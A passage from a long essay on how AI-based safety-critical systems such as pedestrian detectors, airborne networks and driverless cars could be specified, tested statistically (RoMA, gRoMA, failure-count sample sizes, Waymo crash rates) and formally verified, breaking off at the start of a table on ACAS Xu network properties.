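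A pedestrian detector with fixed parameters normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same picture, but it still breaks the chain, because engineers can repeat its behaviour without being able to say which requirement it follows from. The break therefore doesn't depend on randomness, although people often blame it. Zietsman does, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the committee responsible for the standard, refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. That description fits a chatbot that picks its words partly by chance.

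Regulators also lose their method for ruling out extra behaviour. EASA wrote *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) as an interim condition after a company proposed to put a neural network in an aircraft. It lists the absence of "unintended function" among the challenges. An unintended function in ordinary software would usually be found in extraneous code, but in a neural network it could be spread over millions of parameters that are also needed for the network's intended function.

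The first CoDANN report, from 2020, proposed a W-shaped development process. Aircraft engineers usually picture their work as a V, going down from requirements to code and then back up through tests of each level. The W adds a second V in the middle for data and learning. Engineers use the system's requirements to decide what data they need, for example how many pictures of small aircraft against cloud. They settle the metrics and the candidate models before training. Then they train the models, choose one, and test it on data they kept back. Next they convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and test it again, since the conversion can change its accuracy. Finally, someone independent checks that the data matched the requirements and that the team used it properly.

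Cima and colleagues warn that held-out test data is easy to spoil. If a team tries twenty models on it and submits the best one, the reported score will be inflated, partly because that model got lucky. Even if the team is careful, the W-shaped process links requirements to data and test results but leaves a gap where the low-level design used to be. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite set of tests can prove correct behaviour on every possible input, which is one reason people are interested in formal proofs about networks.

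### What ED-324 and NPA 2025-07 would put in its place

The planned standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983, is the industry's attempt to fill that gap. The version that the committee presented in August 2025 covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Applicants for airborne systems can use it only up to level C, the middle of the five levels, so they cannot use it to certify a network whose failure could by itself bring down an airliner. The committee takes a performance-based approach, on the grounds that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

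A clear objective matters more for a trained system than it did for software written under DO-178C. A programmer who has to turn "warn of nearby aircraft" into code will soon ask how near, and whether a hot-air balloon counts. A model can be trained without anyone asking these questions. The answers then depend on the labels in the training data, which may reflect only a labeller's own judgement.

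ED-324 has not been published. In 2020 Mark Roboff, who chaired the committee at SAE, expected a way of complying to be ready by autumn 2022. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found the standard still in draft on 2 October 2026, and EUROCAE now lists a target of 31 December 2026. Separate reports on its use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, should follow by the end of June 2027.

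EASA's rules are not final either. The agency published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly to bring aviation into line with the EU AI Act. It covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March, that the agency had not published its responses as of September, and that a second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular parts of aviation.

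EASA (2026) concedes in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe fully through a "flow-down of requirements". It asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. Applicants must therefore state the function and the domain, control how they select and label data, test the model's robustness, and link this work to the aircraft's safety assessment. The regulator would still need to know the system's purpose, but would no longer expect to trace it through each part of the design.

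Engineers also check completeness differently for AI systems. Under DO-178C, they look for code without a requirement. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence of no gaps in the operational design domain, and suggests dividing the range of conditions into boxes and checking the data in each. The number of boxes grows quickly with each added condition. Ten conditions, such as altitude, haze and the angle of the sun, with five bands each, produce 5^10 boxes, or almost ten million. Engineers also have to decide which conditions to include, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the network.

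The US Federal Aviation Administration has explored a looser alternative called Overarching Properties. As Tambon and colleagues summarise it, an applicant must show that the defined behaviour is what people want, that the system does it under foreseeable conditions, and that anything beyond it has no unacceptable effect on safety. This approach is more realistic for a network than a ban on everything extraneous. It also requires scrutiny of the objective itself, which might have helped with MCAS. But there's no clear checklist for showing any of this, and when Tambon and colleagues wrote in 2021, the approach did not seem to have spread widely.

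### What does a pedestrian look like?

Aviation can define much of what it wants in physical terms, such as angles, distances and speeds. A pedestrian is harder to define this way. People walk beside wheelchairs, wear carnival costumes, hold umbrellas and carry mattresses that hide everything except their feet. A poster of a person isn't a pedestrian, and neither is a reflection in a shop window. An engineer could add rules for all of these cases, but a new case would soon break one of them.

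In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Any attentive human driver would have recognized her as one, but the software switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and its design made no allowance for pedestrians outside crossings.

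An objective can do without a definition when people agree on the cases it covers. Nobody disputes that a woman with a bicycle is a pedestrian, even though engineers can't write a rule that picks out everyone like her. The objective could require the car to stop for whatever three trained observers would independently call a person on foot. The tester would need observers and pictures, but no theory of what people look like. Scooter riders are a different problem, because people disagree about whether they are pedestrians and somebody has to decide.

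Developers already do more or less this when they pay people to label road images. The labellers' instruction sheet is therefore part of the specification, along with the choice of images. Tambon and colleagues similarly argue that specification, which used to apply only to code, must now also cover the data and the learning process. A certifier who reads the requirements but not the instruction sheet has probably missed the rules for labelling scooters.

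### Models that pass the same test and behave differently

Labelled examples cannot fully replace a definition, because many different models can fit the same examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained one type of image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that affects details such as the model's starting parameters. All 50 models got about 76% of the standard test pictures right, typically within about a tenth of a percentage point of one another. On pixelated versions of the pictures, the spread between the models was more than ten times as wide.

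They found the same pattern in models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Models that scored equally well on the ordinary test performed differently on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The developers had never stated that the camera shouldn't matter, and the ordinary test didn't check it, so it was a matter of chance which models worked well on the new photographs. The researchers called such a training process underspecified and recommended extra tests for whatever behaviour the application requires.

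Later work was more encouraging. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on many kinds of changed data and found that those with better scores on the ordinary test usually did better on the changed data too. There were exceptions, including tissue slides from hospitals that were not in the training data. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) pointed out that if several models are equally accurate, a developer can pick the fairest one without losing accuracy.

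The classifiers of 2020 are obsolete, and larger models trained on more varied pictures cope much better with distortions. But a test still cannot distinguish two models that differ only on cases the test leaves out. The maker of the braking system could look for such cases by training ten detectors with different seeds and finding pictures on which they disagree. Each kind of disagreement is a candidate for a new line in the objective. This method won't reveal mistakes that all ten detectors share, and those may well be more dangerous.

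### Certifying only what engineers can specify

Jobst Landgrebe, who works on AI and its mathematics, argues more strictly that nobody can explain how a large neural network reaches its outputs, and that developers should stop trying and instead build AI to explicit, testable specifications. His "certified AI" is a chain of components. Some can be statistical models, but the critical steps, especially the last, must be deterministic and use knowledge engineers have written down, such as rules of logic or laws of physics. He considers it absurd to rely on a statistical model alone for anything critical.

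His main example is a program that answers customers of an electricity company. Statistical models turn a customer's sentence into a logical formula. A theorem prover, a program that draws exact inferences, then checks whether the formula amounts to a particular request, such as cancelling a recent contract. If it does, rules carry out the cancellation. If the program can't match the sentence to any formula, it passes the sentence to a member of staff.

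This design has advantages, since engineers can test the final steps exhaustively and a person handles whatever the program can't process. But Landgrebe's guarantee holds only if the translation into logic is correct, and for the braking system, getting that translation right is nearly the whole problem. The system's last step could be a deterministic rule to brake whenever a pedestrian is in the path, and the car would still hit Elaine Herzberg if the detector reported a bicycle. The proposal suits systems that can stop and ask somebody, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so it has little time to do that.

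Salay and Czarnecki (2019) suggest a compromise in *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications*. Developers who cannot say exactly what a pedestrian is can still write down some things that must be true of any acceptable detector, and use them in training and testing. For the braking system, such statements might include:

- A person in plain view does not disappear from one video frame to the next.
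- If a picture contains a pedestrian, so does its mirror image.
- Nothing six metres tall is a pedestrian.

A tester can check all of these without defining "pedestrian", and the first two need few labels or none, so a tester could easily run them on millions of pictures. These checks catch some embarrassing errors, but a detector that never reports anyone would pass them all. Partial specifications can therefore supplement a performance goal, but they must be paired with some requirement to find actual pedestrians.

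Zietsman accepts that DO-178C-style tracing doesn't work for AI systems themselves, but would require something like it of the documents that govern them, such as the written instructions for an AI agent. Every such document would have to state what success is, how someone will check it, and when the instructions expire. That would improve on many current instructions, though it leaves open whether the agent follows them.

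### Products without a coherent function

A more basic problem than missing detail is that many AI systems don't work. Some have been sold for tasks that no system could perform, such as recognising criminals from their faces. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that debates about AI policy tend to assume the systems work and move on to whether they are ethical.

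A certifier could not test such software against its objective. If the goal is to identify people with a criminal character, there is nothing to compare the outputs with, because no such trait is known to show in a face. The vendor might offer to measure agreement with arrest records. But those records depend partly on whom the police choose to stop, so a high score could mean that the software predicts whom the local police tend to stop. The software would then meet a criterion and a threshold that have no connection to what the vendor advertises.

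Refusing to certify at that point is useful, and the certifier can do it before anyone pays for a test. It is less clear how to treat words such as "responsible" and "aligned", which describe something people do want. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, complains that public and private institutions publish requirements for such properties but often don't provide the methods needed to validate them. With enough work, some of these words could probably become testable objectives for a particular product. Until they do, a certificate for them would describe only the assessor's impression.

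### When objectives conflict

An objective can be impossible to meet as a whole even when each of its parts is clear. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that some American judges consult to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. Its maker replied that the program was fair because a high rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

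Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that both sides could be right about their numbers. Her formula connects four quantities for any group:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR is the miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people flagged among those who don't reoffend. The formula follows from these definitions. The program correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share it wrongly flags, and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who don't reoffend, gives the FPR.

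Suppose a standard demands 80% precision and a 20% miss rate for two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (20% missed) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags (one in five of all flags) | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged, and no software can change that while the other numbers stay fixed. If the standard also required equal false positive rates, no program with these figures could pass. The maker could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep its precision at 80%, but the program would then catch only 100 of the group's 500 reoffenders. The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates or if the program never flags anyone wrongly,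 but neither is likely in a real court.

Even with perfect data, a tester therefore couldn't tell whether the program meets a requirement to "treat both groups fairly". Someone must first decide which kind of error should be equal between the groups and how much of the other kinds to accept in return. That is a political choice, and a testing laboratory is poorly suited to make it. The braking system's trade-off between missed pedestrians and false brakings is less severe, because a better camera can reduce both.

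### Drugs and drivers

An obvious objection is that we already approve drugs and people without a full account of how they work or what they will do. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades while pharmacologists still argue about how it relieves pain. Driving examiners pass people without a specification of how they will behave on every road. In Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, Roboff makes the same argument about pilots. On a check ride, an examiner assesses a pilot in flight without reading the pilot's neurons. He suggests treating AI similarly, with training data as the flight school and simulator tests as the check ride.

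This is a good reply to anyone who would refuse to certify a model until its parameters make sense. It also counts against Landgrebe, who observes that engineers specify and test aircraft very successfully even though they cannot model lift exactly. But it is not an argument against stating an objective. Before a painkiller trial, researchers write down which patients will take the drug, what they will compare it with and what they will measure, such as reported pain after two hours. A company that claimed only that its pill was good for people could not design the trial. A driving examiner has a list of faults and knows how many fail a candidate. Roboff's plan also depends on working out the requirements for the simulators and test procedures.

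Driving examiners also take a lot for granted about human candidates. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes and starts with the candidate reading a number plate. It doesn't check whether the candidate can recognise a child in a raincoat, or knows that a woman pushing a bicycle is a person, because practically everyone who can read the plate can do both. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and the same training pictures. The classifiers were far more alike than any 50 learner drivers, but their equal scores still didn't show how each would handle a pixelated picture. The objective for a detector therefore has to be longer than the one for a human driver, and much of the extra length will be things nobody would think to tell a person.

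## Can a safety goal be expressed as a number and tested?

Once people agree on which failures count, somebody has to decide how many are acceptable and find out whether the system has fewer. The clearest proposal for doing both comes from Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*. They would split certification into two stages. In the first, a public authority fixes an acceptable failure probability, written δ, and the range of inputs over which the system must achieve it, written ε. They think engineering alone can't supply either figure. They compare δ with a speed limit, which a society sets in the knowledge that some people who obey it will still have accidents. (Who may legitimately choose the number is a political question.)

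In the second stage, a statistical test produces an upper bound on the true failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. The tester doesn't need the model's parameters, so a laboratory could test a detector that its maker wants to keep secret, and repeat the test after every update. Anyone who doubted the certificate could also repeat the test with the same δ and ε. This would be a clear improvement on a scheme like CertifAIEd, where the applicant sets the threshold.

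Whether it would work depends on the test. Levy and Perl rely on two existing methods called RoMA and gRoMA.

### How RoMA scores one picture

In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) took inspiration from jet engines. Engines occasionally fail, so manufacturers measure how often and design the aircraft to cope. Levy and Katz wanted a similar measure of how often a neural network fails when random disturbances, such as a scratched lens or a transmission error, affect its input. They excluded deliberate attacks.

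The method starts with a picture that the network classifies correctly, for example as a pedestrian.

1. Make about 1,000 copies and add random noise to each, without changing any pixel value by more than ε.
2. Run every copy through the network and record its confidence in the strongest wrong answer, such as "lamp post".
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses the scale, and check again. If they still don't fit, stop without a result.
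4. Use the mean and standard deviation of the scores to calculate how often the wrong answer's confidence would stay below a chosen cut-off, such as 60%.

For one picture in Levy and Katz, confidence in the strongest wrong answer averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The cut-off of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. A normally distributed score stays below that level about 96% of the time, so the picture's robustness score is about 96%. Levy and Katz use δ for the confidence cut-off, while Levy and Perl use it for the acceptable failure probability.

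The method uses a bell curve because serious errors are rare, and a tester who only counted them might need an enormous number of copies. With the curve, the tester can estimate the frequency of an error that never occurred in the sample, but this reliance on extrapolation is also the method's main weakness. A failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a cut-off about six standard deviations above the mean, and a sample of 1,000 seldom contains anything much beyond three. No check on the sample can confirm the shape of the curve where there are no data. At six standard deviations, if the true standard deviation were just 5% larger than the measured one, the failure rate would be more than five times as high.

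The scores often don't fit the curve. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test pictures that Levy and Katz used gave normally distributed scores before the transformation. With the transformation, the method produced a result about 90% of the time in one experiment and 82% in another. An average over only the pictures with a result could mislead if the network is least stable on the others.

Levy and Perl suggest two ways around this. A tester could try every possible input, which is rarely practical, or narrow ε to a range in which the scores fit and state which inputs the certificate leaves out. But the second option would make the certificate's scope depend partly on which conditions suit the statistics, and drivers can't limit their driving to weather that does.

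### From one picture to a whole category

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extended RoMA from single pictures to categories. The tester draws a sample of pictures from a category, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average, then gives a margin of error.

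They tried this on a classifier for CIFAR10, a standard collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, with 100 pictures from each category. Airplanes scored highest at 99.91%, and cats and ships lowest at 99.52%. In the earlier tests by Levy and Katz, on a different network, noise was more than four times as likely to cause a confident error with a cat as with a truck. Levy and Katz point out that, with separate scores for each category, an engineer could demand a higher score for stop signs than for parking signs.

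The CIFAR10 test had a margin of error of 5 percentage points, more than fifty times the estimated failure rate for airplanes, which was 0.09%. The researchers reported a chance below 0.16% of overestimating the average score by that margin or more. They calculated this with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires fixed limits on the individual scores, but they estimated their limits from the spread of the scores themselves. The natural limits are 0 and 1, which are much wider. With those limits and 100 pictures, the inequality guarantees only that the chance is at most 61%.

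The more serious problem for pedestrians is that gRoMA leaves out every picture that the network gets wrong without added noise. The CIFAR10 classifier was wrong about 6.3% of its test pictures, and those errors didn't lower its score. Suppose the braking system's detector misses 30 out of 100 pedestrians at dusk but almost always recognises the other 70, even when noise is added. Its gRoMA score could be close to 100%. The method can't replace a miss rate because it only measures whether noise turns a right answer into a wrong one.

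*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler test for networks that detect other aircraft. The applicant lists the conditions the system will meet and how often it expects each one. The requirements then set maximum rates of missed aircraft and false alarms, both overall and in particular conditions, and may allow more errors in rare situations that are less dangerous. The tester counts errors on a separate certification dataset that the developers never used, preferably one that an independent party collected. A count like this would include the 30 missed pedestrians. It would also fit the two-stage scheme, because the first stage doesn't require RoMA.

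### Checking the scores against exact counts

There is some evidence that RoMA's estimates are accurate. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared them with the results of an exact method, which divides up the input space and calculates what share of it leads to a violation. The exact method is practical only for very small networks. On six artificial ones, RoMA came within one percentage point of the exact result every time. On networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, RoMA gave scores of 97% to 99% within 16 minutes, but these could not be checked against the exact method, which had not finished after 24 hours.

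Levy and Perl conclude that statistical verification can give the accurate assurances that mission-critical uses demand, but the results for the six networks don't show this. The networks' failure rates ranged from about 11% to 95%, too high for anyone to want to certify them. For the best one, the true rate was 10.60% and RoMA's estimate was 9.64%. An error of about one percentage point is small in that range, but it is ten times as large as a limit of one failure in a thousand.

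The same researchers tested how typing errors affect a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The scores did not fit the bell curve even after the transformation, so the method could offer no guarantee. Its estimate for the better version of the model was 94.44%. The researchers then tried every possible replacement of a single letter and got 94.61%. The estimate was close, which is a good result for the method, although failures were common here too. When a tester can list every relevant input, as in this case, testing them all seems simpler.

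### A target for emergency braking

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic emergency braking system. They did not test a real one, and they say that doing so is a priority for future work. Their target is one failure per billion operating hours, which they borrow from aviation. They divide it among types of disturbance, such as glare, lens scratches and sensor noise:

$$\sum_i \omega_i \times P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i) \le \delta$$

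Here ω is the share of time the system spends with a given disturbance. With easier numbers, suppose the limit is one missed pedestrian per 1,000 encounters. Glare affects 5% of encounters, a scratched lens affects 2%, and sensor noise affects all of them. The maker could then allow a failure rate of 0.4% from glare, 1% from scratches and 0.06% from noise, because 0.05 × 0.004 + 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.0006 = 0.001. This is a sensible way to turn a goal into engineering tasks. It also means that a car with a scratched lens could miss pedestrians at ten times the overall limit.

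The units in the illustration don't match, because the target is a rate per hour and RoMA produces a probability per noisy picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 in an hour. If every picture were a separate chance of disaster, the limit per picture would be about one in a hundred trillion. In practice, one missed picture seldom matters, and misses tend to come in runs, so the right conversion depends on how long a typical run lasts. Levy and Perl don't provide a conversion.

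The paper acknowledges other limits. Random noise might miss a small but dangerous region of inputs, in which case an unsafe system would pass. The certificate also doesn't cover inputs outside the tested domain.

### How many trials does a number require?

The cost of evidence is easiest to see if the tester simply counts failures. Suppose a system's true failure rate is exactly δ and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − δ)^*n*. The tester wants that chance to be no more than some small number α, so that a system at the limit would rarely pass by luck:

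$$(1-\delta)^n \le \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\delta)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\delta}$$

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so the tester needs about 4,600 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a different answer. If there are no failures in *n* trials, it places the true rate below √(ln(1/α)/2*n*). For this bound to be no higher than δ, the tester needs

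$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\delta^2}$$

Squaring δ makes an enormous difference when δ is small.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, by counting | Trials needed, by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

*(99% confidence, no failures observed)*

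Hoeffding's inequality works for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it doesn't account for how little the results vary when failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. They say a developer can use it to calculate the sample size for one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. The sample in gRoMA consists of pictures, so the developer would need about 2.3 quintillion of them (the last figure in the table), or roughly 280 million for every person alive.

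Counting takes far less effort, and it is practical for modest goals. The first section's example threshold for the braking system was no contact in at least 99% of runs, which would take about 460 runs without contact to show. Stopping in 99 out of 100 runs is weak evidence, because a car that hits the dummy 3% of the time would do at least that well almost one time in five.

A maker also has to build in a margin. A system that fails exactly once in a thousand trials has only a 1% chance of completing 4,600 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it can fail no more than about once in 44,000 trials. Allowing one failure would reduce the margin the maker needs, but the tester would then have to run about 6,600 trials for the same confidence.

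All of these figures are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A video of one pedestrian may contain 4,600 frames, but it is much closer to one trial than to 4,600. Driving 4,600 times at the same dummy on the same dry track would have a similar problem. The test conditions need to vary as they do on the road, which usually costs more than repeating the same test.

### One failure in a billion hours

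The aviation target that Levy and Perl borrow comes from a fairly rough calculation. European guidance on aircraft systems explains that serious accidents from operational and airframe causes used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and that about a tenth of them were caused by system failures, or one in ten million hours. The guidance then assumes that an airliner has about a hundred possible system failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and divides that rate equally among them, which allows each failure once in a billion flight hours.

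Nobody demonstrates this goal by flying, because it would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years for a single aircraft. For hardware, engineers instead measure the failure rates of individual parts, which fail more often, and combine the results. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

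By contrast, DO-178C, the aviation software standard, explicitly attaches no failure rate to its levels, so certifiers rely on traced requirements and tests. Levy and Perl note that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That record is impressive, even though it leaves out accidents caused by faulty requirements, like those behind MCAS. But it is evidence for careful development, and it is little evidence of whether testing software against a numerical target would work.

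Two papers from 1993 explain why aviation avoided such a test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that the necessary testing would take far too long. They also considered redundancy, which works for pumps and for software would mean running several versions of a program side by side. Experiments had found that programmers who work separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so engineers can't multiply the versions' failure rates to get the failure rate of the whole system. Showing that the versions fail independently would take about as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

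In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who has no prior opinion about a program and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing. The assessor should give it only about even odds of surviving another 1,000 hours. To be confident about a billion hours, the assessor needs either a test of roughly that length or very strong evidence of another kind. They doubted that evidence such as good development practice could be strong enough.

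A pedestrian detector is easier to test than a flight computer in one respect. At 1,000 pictures a second, a computer can test it on 4.6 billion simulated pictures in 53 days. But the rarest failures probably involve things the simulator's designers didn't think of, so we would mostly learn about the simulator from a longer run. Ordinary testing can easily verify a failure limit of one in a thousand, and may be able to verify one in a million for some tasks. One in a billion is a reasonable goal, but a certificate shouldn't state that a test has shown it.

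### As safe as a careful and competent driver

Regulators can avoid choosing a number from scratch by comparing the system with people. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes British roads safer. The quoted phrase resembles the wording of the offence of careless driving, so courts are used to applying a similar test to individual drivers.

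The standard of a careful and competent driver is harder to turn into a crash rate than that of an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. To calculate how often careful and competent drivers crash, a researcher would need to know how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, and nobody records that. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard to evaluate how its cars avoid collisions, but it can't produce a matching crash rate without the mileage data.

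A tester could still compare an automated system with a careful and competent driver in individual situations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system in simulation. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A regulator could simulate a careful and competent driver in the same scenarios, although someone would have to decide how quickly that driver reacts.

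The average driver is easier to measure, but comparing automated cars with that average takes a lot of driving when the outcome is rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars are 20% better than people would take about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so the minimum for them is only about 4 million miles.

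### Which questions Waymo's mileage can answer

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company publishes crash rates for these miles alongside a benchmark for human drivers. It calculates the benchmark from police reports and official mileage in the same areas, and adjusts it for where its cars drive.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
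|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals here are based on the approximate number of crashes and don't account for any error in the benchmark. The last interval is the widest because it is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts.

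An independent study reached similar conclusions using a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident. Across all companies, only 22% of the crashes met that test.

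Waymo had 64 such crashes in driverless operation, a rate 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32). One reason for the low injury rate is that nearly half of the cars were empty when they crashed.

In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the benchmark in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most, while the IIHS study covers the whole urban area. Waymo's method also counts more of its own crashes. The overall reduction in injury crashes is still 82% by one method and 81% by the other, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a convenient choice of benchmark. But if a standard set a maximum number of crashes per million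 miles, the choice of method could decide whether a company passed.

The evidence is less clear for pedestrians. Waymo reports 7 crashes with injured pedestrians, against an expected 93. The smaller IIHS sample had only one pedestrian crash and a ratio of 0.24, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69. On the IIHS data alone, Waymo's cars could have been much safer for pedestrians than human drivers or considerably more dangerous.

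There isn't yet enough data to tell whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet no safer than people would have none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, the same rate would produce about six, and a fleet's better record would be statistically significant only if it had at most one. Cars with 95% fewer serious crashes probably also kill fewer people, but that is an inference from serious crashes to fatal ones.

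A car that crashes less often than the average driver is not necessarily safe, as Teoh and colleagues point out, because the average includes impaired and aggressive drivers. Waymo bases its claim that a new version is safe enough on a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, and uses the crash data afterwards to check its process. The crash data also combine many versions of the software. If Waymo drove 5 million miles a week, a single version would need more than a year without a fatal crash to reach 275 million miles, and the company would surely want to update it before then.

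Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that American operators must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which is possible for every company that files reports but doesn't show how often any of them crashes. A certificate that used a crash rate as its performance goal would have to require companies to report mileage.

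Most of this evidence also arrives after the cars are on the road. Operators usually start with a small fleet and use its record to justify a larger one. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping", consider it inevitable, and offer a method for limiting the risk at each step. A certifier could take the same approach by approving a few hundred cars based on track tests and simulation, and raising the number only as the mileage without serious crashes grows.

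## When can a mathematical proof serve as the evidence?

Testing covers only a sample of cases, so a car that avoids the dummy in 4,600 runs may still hit it in the next one. In formal verification, an engineer describes the system and the required property in the same mathematical language, then proves that the property holds for every permitted input.

Suppose a braking controller must never request more than 100 bar of hydraulic pressure, and its last line of code outputs the smaller of 100 and the pressure that the rest of the program calculated. No tests are needed to show that this code keeps the request within the limit, because the smaller of two numbers is never larger than either. Most proofs about software are far longer, but they give the same kind of assurance and have the same weakness. If a valve sticks, the real pressure may exceed 100 bar even though the proof is correct.

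### Proving a property of ACAS Xu

A neural network is also a mathematical object, so engineers can prove things about it if it is small enough. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It can advise an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or report "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can keep its course. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so developers trained 45 small networks that could replace the table and fit in less than 3 megabytes.

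Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tried to prove ten properties of these networks. One of them concerns another aircraft, the intruder, that is straight ahead and approaching. In words, the network must not report "clear of conflict". In symbols, the property covers every combination of inputs within these ranges:

| Input | Permitted range | In everyday terms |
|---|---|---|
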